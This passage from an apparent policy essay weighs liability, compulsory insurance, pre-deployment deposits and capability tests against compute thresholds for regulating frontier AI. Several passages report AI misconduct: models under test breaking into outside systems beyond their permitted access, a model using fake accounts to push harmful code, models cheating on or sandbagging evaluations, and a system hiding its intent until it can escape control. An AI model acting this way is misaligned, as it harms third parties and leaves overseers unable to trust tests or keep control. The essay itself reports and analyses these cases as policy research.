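Using punitive damages as the remedy depends on small accidents being much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the largest a developer can insure against. With only ten warning accidents per catastrophe, that multiple falls to ten.

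In his original paper, Weil assumed that developers could insure against up to $1 trillion of harm, but he told AXRP that existing policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. If 1,000 smaller accidents are expected for every catastrophe, charging developers $10 billion per accident would cover a catastrophe of $10 trillion, but with only ten expected accidents it would cover just $100 billion. In the example with a 1 in 100 chance of an accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe, the accident is 100 times as likely, so the same charge would cover $1 trillion. If the catastrophe did $5 trillion of damage, the developer would have to pay $50 billion for the smaller accident.

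A startup worth $500 million couldn't pay for even $10 billion of harm. If an accident that harmful has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the startup's expected cost is at most $5 million, a twentieth of the $100 million it should face. Punitive damages would charge the company for that risk after a more common kind of accident, but they don't give it more money to pay.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, describes how an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several other services. According to the reports he cites, the stolen data were fairly harmless test answers, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible. This resembles the cases Weil has in mind, since the damage seems small compared with what a similar break-in could do. Porcaro uses the incident to argue for strict liability, but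 warns that courts have traditionally applied it to activities that risk physical harm, not data theft.

Other dangers might give fewer warnings. Weil himself describes a system that behaves well until it can escape human control. It might cause no small accidents, so nobody would have grounds to sue before the catastrophe. A group building a biological weapon would also have reason to avoid a small accident first.

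Developers might also prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without making a catastrophe less likely. In the 1 in 100 example, suppose a filter costs $20 million and makes the smaller accident ten times rarer, but doesn't affect the larger one. The developer's expected punitive damages fall from $100 million to $10 million, so it saves $70 million after paying for the filter. The chance of catastrophe is still 1 in 10,000, but society gets only a tenth as many warnings.

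Weil acknowledges this danger. He would increase punitive damages only to the extent that the best way of preventing the small accident would also reduce the risk of the large one. In the filter example, the court would award nothing extra, so the developer couldn't save money by hiding the problem. But the developer also wouldn't have to pay for the catastrophic risk. Weil's approach works best for dangers that show up early in small accidents with the same cause.

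### Centerpiece or gap-filler?

Weil was answering van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who give liability a supporting role in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). (Tort law lets people sue for harm other than a broken contract.) They think liability can fill the gap until proper regulation exists and support that regulation afterwards. They value it because courts can adapt to each case and a company would find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency. But if they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation.

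One of their objections is that courts might develop clear rules for AI too slowly, because a case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment and most cases settle first. Weil agrees that judge-made rules have this problem and wants legislatures to set liability rules in advance. Those rules could then influence developers before anyone wins a case.

Another objection is that liability's effect on a developer depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Suppose five companies could release similar models, each with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, but the companies' estimates range from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. The most optimistic company expects to pay almost nothing and releases its model first. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins the auction. A rule that requires every company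 to run the same tests doesn't depend on their own estimates of the risk.

The two sides also disagree about innovation. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability makes developers pay for the harm their models cause even though they don't receive all the benefits. Weil would use subsidies to account for the benefits that go to others. Ramakrishnan replies in his later article that a general subsidy doesn't correct a developer's incentives in particular decisions. If a user asks for code that is probably harmless but could help a criminal, a strictly liable developer still has a reason to make the model refuse, however large its subsidy.

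Weil accepts that liability can't address every risk. If one company publishes a powerful model and a competitor responds by rushing out an unsafe one, victims can't realistically sue the first company. A developer might be unable to protect its model from a foreign government's hackers, however much it would have to pay afterwards. Liability would also be much less effective if a government took over the laboratories. He therefore supports some direct regulation, along with subsidies and international agreements.

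Ramakrishnan has moved further towards regulation since 2024, when he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that it might be too early for detailed rules because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't emerged. By 2026, he thought they were emerging. He suggests that legislatures could add damages when a developer failed to look for the danger or hire independent experts, and could even make its directors personally liable. But he doubts this would be enough, and wants a legal duty to investigate risks before harm occurs.

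### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with higher coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A company that couldn't raise enough money to cover the risk itself would need an insurer to agree to cover the model before releasing it. Weil admits that this makes the requirement partly a form of advance regulation.

Insurance helps most with small companies. Suppose the model built by the same $500 million startup has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $10 billion of damage. Without insurance, the startup's expected loss is $5 million. If it must insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium is $100 million. A precaution that halves the risk then saves the startup $50 million instead of $2.5 million, and the saving comes straight away if the insurer can check that the precaution works.

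Insurance raises the most that someone stands to lose, but it doesn't remove the limit. If a catastrophe causes $1 trillion in harm and the policy stops at $10 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the remaining $990 billion, much as an uninsured developer has no financial reason to care about harm beyond what it could pay.

Insurance can also make companies more careless, since someone else pays for their accidents. This is called moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if insurers do enough to counter it, for example by inspecting companies, charging riskier ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks this could happen in frontier AI but probably won't without government intervention.

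Trout proposes an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages developers to form a single specialized insurer, ideally one they own together. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' disasters and have a reason to watch them. The requirement would also ban a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because that would leave the risk with the developer. A single insurer also avoids another winner's curse, in which the insurer that most underestimates the danger offers the lowest price and gets the business.

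Van der Merwe and colleagues are less confident. They note that some researchers think people overstate how well insurers control their customers. Insurers may also refuse to cover risks that are so uncertain and potentially so large.

### The nuclear bargain

Since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear plant operators have had to buy insurance, and the law has capped their liability. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap equals the most insurance the industry can obtain. Victims can receive some compensation quickly, but the damage from an accident can far exceed the cap. Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could encourage AI developers to accept strict safety standards and independent certification in return.

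Weil rejects this model for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but he wants liability to prevent catastrophes, so he would have developers and their insurers bear as much of the largest losses as possible. He adds that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, while nobody can write rules that would do the same for very powerful AI.

A cap on liability weakens deterrence most at the largest companies, which are also the ones most able to pay for a serious accident. A $10 billion cap would cut the maximum loss for a developer worth $500 billion by 98%, but it would change nothing for a developer worth $5 billion, which already can't lose more than it is worth.

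Shielding developers from lawsuits if they follow safety rules has a similar drawback. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a protected company has less reason to go beyond the rules, and that safety practices could stop improving while the science is still at an early stage.

### A penalty before the catastrophe

A government can also collect money before anyone suffers harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies a race in which the first developer to deploy a very powerful system wins the whole market. A disaster would hurt the loser as much as the winner, so a developer can't protect itself by letting its rival go first.

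Suppose each system has a 90% chance of being safe, the market is worth V to the winner, and deployment costs $100 billion. A disaster would cost each of the two developers $1 trillion, whichever of them caused it. A developer compares going first with letting its rival do so:

go first: 0.9V − $100 billion − 0.1 × $1 trillion

let the rival go first: −0.1 × $1 trillion

The cost of the disaster is the same on both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice. Each developer wants to go first as soon as V exceeds $111 billion. If the two acted together, they would count both losses and wait until V reached $333 billion. Making the disaster worse doesn't slow the race, and Tan expects that smaller disasters wouldn't slow it either, because the prize for winning remains.

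Tan proposes requiring developers to hand over a deposit before deployment. A developer would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Only the developer that goes first risks losing this money, so the deposit affects its decision to deploy even though the risk of disaster, which all developers share, does not.

Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice the loss each developer would suffer in a disaster, or $2 trillion in this example, and accepts that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe. In the calculation, though, the developer loses the deposit only if its system proves unsafe. If the developer instead loses the deposit whenever it deploys without a certificate, as Tan describes the rule, $200 billion has the same effect. With a 1% chance of disaster, $20 billion would be enough.

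These figures include only the two developers' losses. If a disaster would also cost the rest of the world $8 trillion, the deposit at a 1% risk rises to $100 billion. Tan notes that even a deposit that is too small makes developers wait longer than they would without one. Whoever issues the certificate has to be able to tell a safe system from an unsafe one before its release.

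## The case for regulating what models can do

The safety certificate that Tan's deposit depends on would have to be based on a test. Supporters of capability-based rules think such tests should determine most of a developer's legal obligations, because a model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous whether it took 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP to train. A rule based on tests would exempt a very large but harmless model and cover a small model with a dangerous skill. It also wouldn't need a new compute threshold each time developers found a better algorithm. But testing what a model can do takes much more work than counting the operations used to train it.

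### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues would use each kind of threshold for a different decision. The compute threshold is their first filter. A capability threshold specifies an ability and determines whether a developer must add safeguards before a risky step, such as releasing the model. A risk threshold sets the likelihood and severity of harm that society will accept. Ideally, it would directly determine whether the developer may take that step, but for now Koessler and colleagues would use it mainly to set the capability thresholds.

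British nuclear regulation uses risk thresholds of this kind. A plant's yearly chance of killing any given member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

A hypothetical example shows how a risk threshold could lead to a capability threshold. A government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Analysts count 50 criminal groups that would attempt one. They estimate that a model limited to explaining hacking techniques would raise each group's chance of success by one in a million, adding 0.5 in 10,000 overall, which is within the limit. A model that can carry out the whole attack unaided would raise each group's chance by 1 in 10,000, adding 50 in 10,000. The capability threshold should therefore be set somewhere below the ability to carry out an attack unaided. The same calculation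 shows how strong the safeguards must be for a model above the threshold. If they stop 99% of criminal use of the unaided attacker, the added chance falls to 0.5 in 10,000.

Any of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, and a company would have a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to settle them. They still see a benefit in setting the limit first, because a company then can't see its results and decide that whatever risk they imply is acceptable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may cover a very broad range and give no clear threshold. They prefer to set "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, with a safety margin for the uncertainty.

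### From an ability to a legal duty

A capability rule starts by naming an ability precisely enough to test. For example, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also gets that rating if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

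Someone then has to choose a test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, uses three sets of tests. The simplest has 22 short challenges, each on a narrow skill. Another requires the model to carry out a whole attack, including planning and recovering from mistakes, and the last requires it to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. A model may have every narrow skill and still fail to combine them, so the short challenges are more useful for ruling out a danger than for confirming it.

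The tester next has to get the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. This means switching off safeguards and supplying tools, time and enough computing power for long attempts. When Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, raised the usual limits on computing power during tests, AI agents solved harder tasks and the most advanced models appeared to improve at a different rate. A rule therefore has to specify how much computing power a test allows, or two laboratories could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

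To set the pass mark, Raman and colleagues recommend comparing the model with a suitable base case, so that testers can tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one. For a biological weapon, the base case might be what the same person could do with a search engine and a textbook. The pass mark should also include a margin of safety, because fine-tuning or better tools can make a model more capable after the test.

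Finally, the rule needs a consequence, such as further tests, tighter security, restricted access or a ban on release. Early tests of Astra, then unreleased, were strong enough that OpenAI could not "rule out" that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold. OpenAI expanded the testing of its safeguards and security without waiting for proof. A law could similarly require the developer to show that a model is below the threshold, instead of requiring the regulator to show that it is above. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI later launched a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a Critical rating. Crossing the threshold led to more safeguards but did not prevent the release.

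In the United States, developers have made most of these choices themselves. No federal law requires them to get a model approved before release, though the MONITOR Act would. The executive branch tests some models but leaves the decision to release them with the developer. In 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to test models together, and that year they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment. These tests were voluntary. In July 2026 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart, AISI, published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it behind the leading American models in cyber capability.

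### The cyber range results

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a complete attack. In The Last Ones, an earlier range that AISI uses, the model attempts a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

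AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave it to three OpenAI models, and Constantin reports these results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
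|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours. The test is therefore a better guide to what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards than to what an ordinary customer could do.

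Even with these advantages, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. That contrast is a strong argument for testing capabilities directly. If both generations took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, California's compute threshold applies equally to both, even though only one can break into a network like this for a few hundred dollars.

The jump from no successes to all successes partly reflects how a range is scored. Irregular's graded tests of real software and hardware also showed large gains, but from a starting point well above zero. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult class.

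An attack succeeds only if every step does, so a moderate improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of success. In an attack with 32 steps and no second tries, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds 3% of the time, while one that is right 99% of the time succeeds 72% of the time. A regulator who records only completed attacks would see almost nothing until shortly before the model became dangerous. Recording individual steps as well would give an earlier warning, which the law could use to trigger lighter duties.

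Zero Energy also shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. Once a model succeeds in every run, the range can measure further improvement only in time and cost. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has a similar problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's ability to do AI research is also getting harder to measure. A law that named one test would soon be out of date, much like a law that names one FLOP figure, and writing a new test takes longer than choosing a new figure.

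### A trial with people

Much of the worry about AI and biological weapons is about what a model lets an untrained person do, and testing the model alone can't show that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

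Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI help had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of producing a statistically significant difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The trial is good evidence that these models didn't turn most novices into competent biologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help at all.

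Given such results, a capability rule could require strict cyber safeguards and lighter biological ones for the same model, which a single compute threshold can't do. But Hong and colleagues' February 2026 results describe models from summer 2025. The Astra models are more than a year newer, so comparing the two studies doesn't show that AI helps hackers more than it helps would-be biologists. Trials with people are slow, so a regulator that waited for one before every decision would always be judging old models.

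### Where to set the pass mark

Even a good test makes mistakes in both directions. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones will catch 40 dangerous models, miss 10, and flag about 48 safe ones. More than half of the models it flags will be safe.

The share of false alarms rises when dangerous models are rarer. If only five models in 1,000 are dangerous, the same test catches four and stops about 50 safe ones, so 93% of its alarms are false. Using compute to choose which models to test helps if dangerous models are more common among large ones.

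A stricter pass mark catches more dangerous models and stops more safe ones. How strict it should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Say that wrongly stopping a safe model costs $50 million. The cost of a miss is the damage a dangerous model would do, multiplied by the chance that it does it. With a one in ten chance, $1 billion of damage makes each miss cost $100 million on average, and $50 billion of damage makes it cost $5 billion. The total cost of all mistakes under three possible pass marks is then:

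| Pass mark | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped | Total if a miss costs $100 million | Total if a miss costs $500 million | Total if a miss costs $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 60%, wrongly flags 1%) | 20 | 9.5 | $2.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $100.5 billion |
| Middle (catches 80%, wrongly flags 5%) | 10 | 47.5 | $3.4 billion | $7.4 billion | $52.4 billion |
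| Strict (catches 95%, wrongly flags 20%) | 2.5 | 190 | $9.8 billion | $10.8 billion | $22.0 billion |

The lenient mark is cheapest if a miss costs $100 million, the middle one at $500 million and the strict one at $5 billion. Moving from the middle mark to the strict one prevents 7.5 misses but stops another 142.5 safe models, or 19 for each miss prevented. The move is therefore worthwhile if a miss costs more than 19 times as much as a false alarm, or $950 million here. For a catastrophe that could kill millions, the best pass mark would stop a great many safe models.

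A regulator can ease this trade-off by following a failed first test with a second, more thorough one. A false alarm then costs perhaps $1 million instead of $50 million, which makes a strict first mark much easier to justify. Suppose the second test catches 90% of the dangerous models that reach it and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Together, the two tests miss about seven dangerous models and stop 19 safe ones, both fewer than with the middle mark. This works only if the two tests are wrong about different models, and a model that hides an ability in one test may well hide it in the other.

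### When a test misses an ability

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers can miss an ability through bad luck alone. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, testers who made only three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no success. Even ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. A criminal can keep trying, and 100 attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total less than $17,000.

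More attempts, larger budgets and agreed procedures reduce this problem, and AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments. A law could also make a low score count only if the testers had spent at least as much as a serious attacker would.

Spending more doesn't help if a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed they were being evaluated. The improvement is reassuring only if it came from better training, and the scores can't show whether it did.

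Scores can also be too high. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that reaches the goal by a shortcut may not have the skill being tested. Testers can check for cheating by reading records of what the model did. Hidden ability is harder to find, though AISI has compared ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that the company's models might recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes.

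These problems make capability tests less trustworthy as a reason to lift duties than as a reason to impose them. If a model breaks into Zero Energy and the records show no shortcut, it has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

### Tests that come after the model is in use

By the time testers have a model to examine, the developer's employees may be using it every day. In July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. A rule requiring tests only before public release wouldn't have applied to that model.

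Outside testers' results can come even later. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model to the public the following week, and AISI published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the release.

A law could require tests at intervals during training, and again before a developer's own staff start using the model. Anthropic already reviews models before deploying them internally. Outsiders can also help assess models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

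Timing matters most for models with published weights, because a developer can't recall them after a bad result. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, restricting access to a dangerous closed model gives society only a few months to prepare, unless the rule also covers developers of open models.

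Testing models for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. The models ran without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities should also set security standards for the testers.

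### Tests that the developer runs on itself

Under the companies' own policies, the developer chooses the threshold, designs the test, tries to draw out the model's ability and interprets the score. It can also change the threshold later. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. These changes may be improvements, but a company under commercial pressure has an interest in where the thresholds are set.

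In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of the same report that deals with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

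This supports the view that regulators should watch capability, since the safety argument rested mostly on a lack of ability. That argument also weakens with each more capable model, so an assurance that was reasonable when given could be wrong within months.

METR's other reviews show that conclusions can depend heavily on who interprets the evidence. Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. For the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a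 law had attached duties to that threshold, whether they applied could have depended on who assessed the models.

Outside reviewers depend on what a company lets them see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR had much wider access for a later study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust. A statute could let government testers see such evidence without the company's permission, and protect trade secrets without letting the company control what the testers conclude.

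However, inspectors with better access would still need a way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled one. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. The case for capability rules is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks than for loss of control, because an inspector can check whether a model broke into a network but has no comparable way to check what it would do if it had the chance to escape control.

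## How well does training compute track danger?

Capability tests come late and take a lot of work, so most laws still start by counting training compute. Compute is a proxy, something measurable that governments regulate in place of the harm it is thought to predict. How well this works depends on how closely compute tracks harm and how developers respond once a rule makes using more compute burdensome.

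### Acting on a stand-in for harm

Economists generally advise governments to act as directly as they can on whatever does the damage, which is called the principle of targeting. If factory smoke harms the neighbours, for example, the government should tax the smoke rather than the coal. A coal tax gives a factory no reason to fit a filter, because the factory pays the same tax with or without one.

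It is often impractical for a government to charge each person for the harm that person does. *Direct versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities* (1976), by the economists Jerry Green and Eytan Sheshinski, studies taxes and subsidies on goods related to the harmful activity, which can help in such cases. A city that can't charge drivers for rush-hour congestion, for example, might subsidise trains. Charging for harm is especially impractical for catastrophic AI risk, because the charge would come after the disaster and the developer probably couldn't pay it.

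*The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple way to measure how much is lost by taxing a proxy for harm instead of the harm itself. It compares three taxes on a group of related products. The ideal tax charges each product for the harm it does. A uniform tax charges every product the average harm. The proxy tax varies only with something the government can measure, such as a car's fuel-economy rating. Under certain conditions, the best proxy tax follows the straight line that best predicts harm from the measured variable, and the R-squared of that line is the share of the ideal tax's advantage over the uniform tax that the proxy tax captures. R-squared runs from 0, when the line predicts no better than the average, to 1, when it predicts perfectly.

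Suppose five AI models have compute scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each unit of their use does harm of 1, 3, 2, 6 and 8. A uniform tax charges 4 per unit. The best tax on compute is:

tax = 1.7 × compute − 1.1

This charges the five models 0.6, 2.3, 4.0, 5.7 and 7.4. The loss to society grows with the square of each error in the tax. The squared errors add up to 34 under the uniform tax and 5.1 under the compute tax, so:

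R-squared = 1 − 5.1/34 = 0.85

Adding a sixth model with a compute score of 1 and harm of 7 changes the best line to 2.1 + 0.9 × compute. The compute tax is then 3 for each of the two smallest models, although one does harm of 1 and the other harm of 7. The squared errors total 41.5 under the uniform tax and 30.7 under the compute tax. R-squared falls to about 0.26, so one small, dangerous model has removed most of the benefit of measuring compute.

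A tax can still be useful when its R-squared is low. With no tax, the squared errors for the six models would add up to 163, and a uniform tax removes about three-quarters of that loss. The R-squared of 0.26 means that basing the tax on compute adds little to that reduction.

### When the result holds

Jacobsen and colleagues assume a competitive market with no other failure and a fixed list of products, each of which does a fixed amount of harm per unit, whatever the tax. They also assume that demand responds linearly to price over the relevant range. The tax errors must be unrelated to how strongly buyers of each product respond to its price, and close substitutes must be no more likely than other products to have similar tax errors.

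AI fits these conditions poorly. The harm from one model depends on society's defences and on which other models exist. Training runs are often all-or-nothing, so demand for compute doesn't change smoothly. R-squared overstates how well a compute tax works if models of similar compute compete mainly with each other, and understates it if models with similar tax errors compete mainly with each other. The most important problem is the condition that the list of products is fixed, because a developer can redesign a model to need less of whatever the government taxes.

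Still, the method shows how much a sensible-looking proxy can miss. American fuel-economy rules treat two cars with the same rating alike, even if one lasts many more miles. Jacobsen and colleagues found that the ratings explained only 29% of the variation in cars' lifetime carbon dioxide emissions. Errors in the laboratory tests behind the ratings mattered much less, since a policy based on the older, noisier tests still captured more than 95% of the possible gain. Training compute has a similar gap because it doesn't indicate how much people will use the model or for what.

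### A filter needs a different test

A compute threshold that triggers safety tests has to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, but it doesn't have to predict how much harm each model will do. Two error rates measure how well it does this: the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous models that fall below the threshold, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless models above it.

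R-squared can be a bad guide to how well either a compute tax or a compute filter would work. Suppose ten models have compute scores from 1 to 10. The first nine are harmless, and the tenth does harm of 10. R-squared is only 0.27, because a straight line fits a sudden jump badly, and the best compute tax would charge the dangerous model about a third of the harm it does. But a filter with a threshold just below 10 would catch the dangerous model and pass the other nine. In the earlier group of six, R-squared is nearly the same, yet a threshold just below 4 misses one of the three models with harm above 5. So evidence that compute predicts harm poorly on average counts heavily against a tax but much less against a filter.

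A compute threshold that misses few dangerous models can still flag mostly harmless ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If only ten of those were dangerous, the other 94% would be false alarms.

### How closely capability follows compute

There have been no AI catastrophes, so nobody can estimate how closely training compute tracks catastrophic harm. Researchers have instead measured an earlier link in the chain from compute to harm, the relationship between compute and scores on capability tests.

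Among frontier models, more compute still goes with more capability. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. Epoch's index of frontier capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. These parallel trends don't show that compute causes the gains, so comparisons between models are more informative.

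The most detailed comparison comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated how much of the difference in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from compute, release date and developer. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%.

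Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among models from ten major developers. But for the best-scoring model of each period, it accounted for 77% of the score at the start and 88% by the end. The 32% figure is the relevant one for a tax, because it concerns the differences between models, while compute's share of the leading model's score matters more for a filter meant to catch new dangers.

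Even models from the same company differ widely in how efficiently they turn compute into scores. Mertens and colleagues ranked models by this efficiency, after adjusting for developer and release date, and found that a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. At that ratio, an efficient model trained with 10^25 FLOP would score as well as an inefficient one trained with 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but California's threshold would cover only the inefficient model.

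The ratio was 186 for mathematics, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have aimed specifically at mathematical ability. Catastrophic misuse also depends on special skills, such as finding flaws in software, so compute may predict dangerous abilities less well than general ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found similar specialisation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test that involved images.

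Training compute predicts a model's capabilities best when little else changes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) looks at two families of open models, Llama and Qwen, in which each developer trained several sizes by similar methods. It reports a roughly straight-line relationship between the logarithm of training compute and the logarithm of the length of task a model could complete. But a regulator has to compare models from different developers and years.

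How well compute appears to track danger also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI notes in *Benchmark correlations* that capability is strongly correlated with both training compute and release date, so the correlations between tests depend on the range of models in the sample. Comparing tiny models with huge ones will make compute look like a better guide than it is among models close to a threshold. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found the relationship in the title but had to leave out many of the best models because nobody outside the companies could estimate their compute.

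Even a perfect measure of capability would not fully predict harm. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) lists training data, the setting in which people use the model and safety work as other factors. If compute affects harm only through capability, and both relationships are linear, the two R-squared values multiply. With an R-squared of 0.8 between compute and capability and 0.5 between capability and harm, the R-squared between compute and harm would be only 0.4. The 0.5 is an invented figure for illustration, and nobody has measured the real one for catastrophes.

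### Less compute for the same ability

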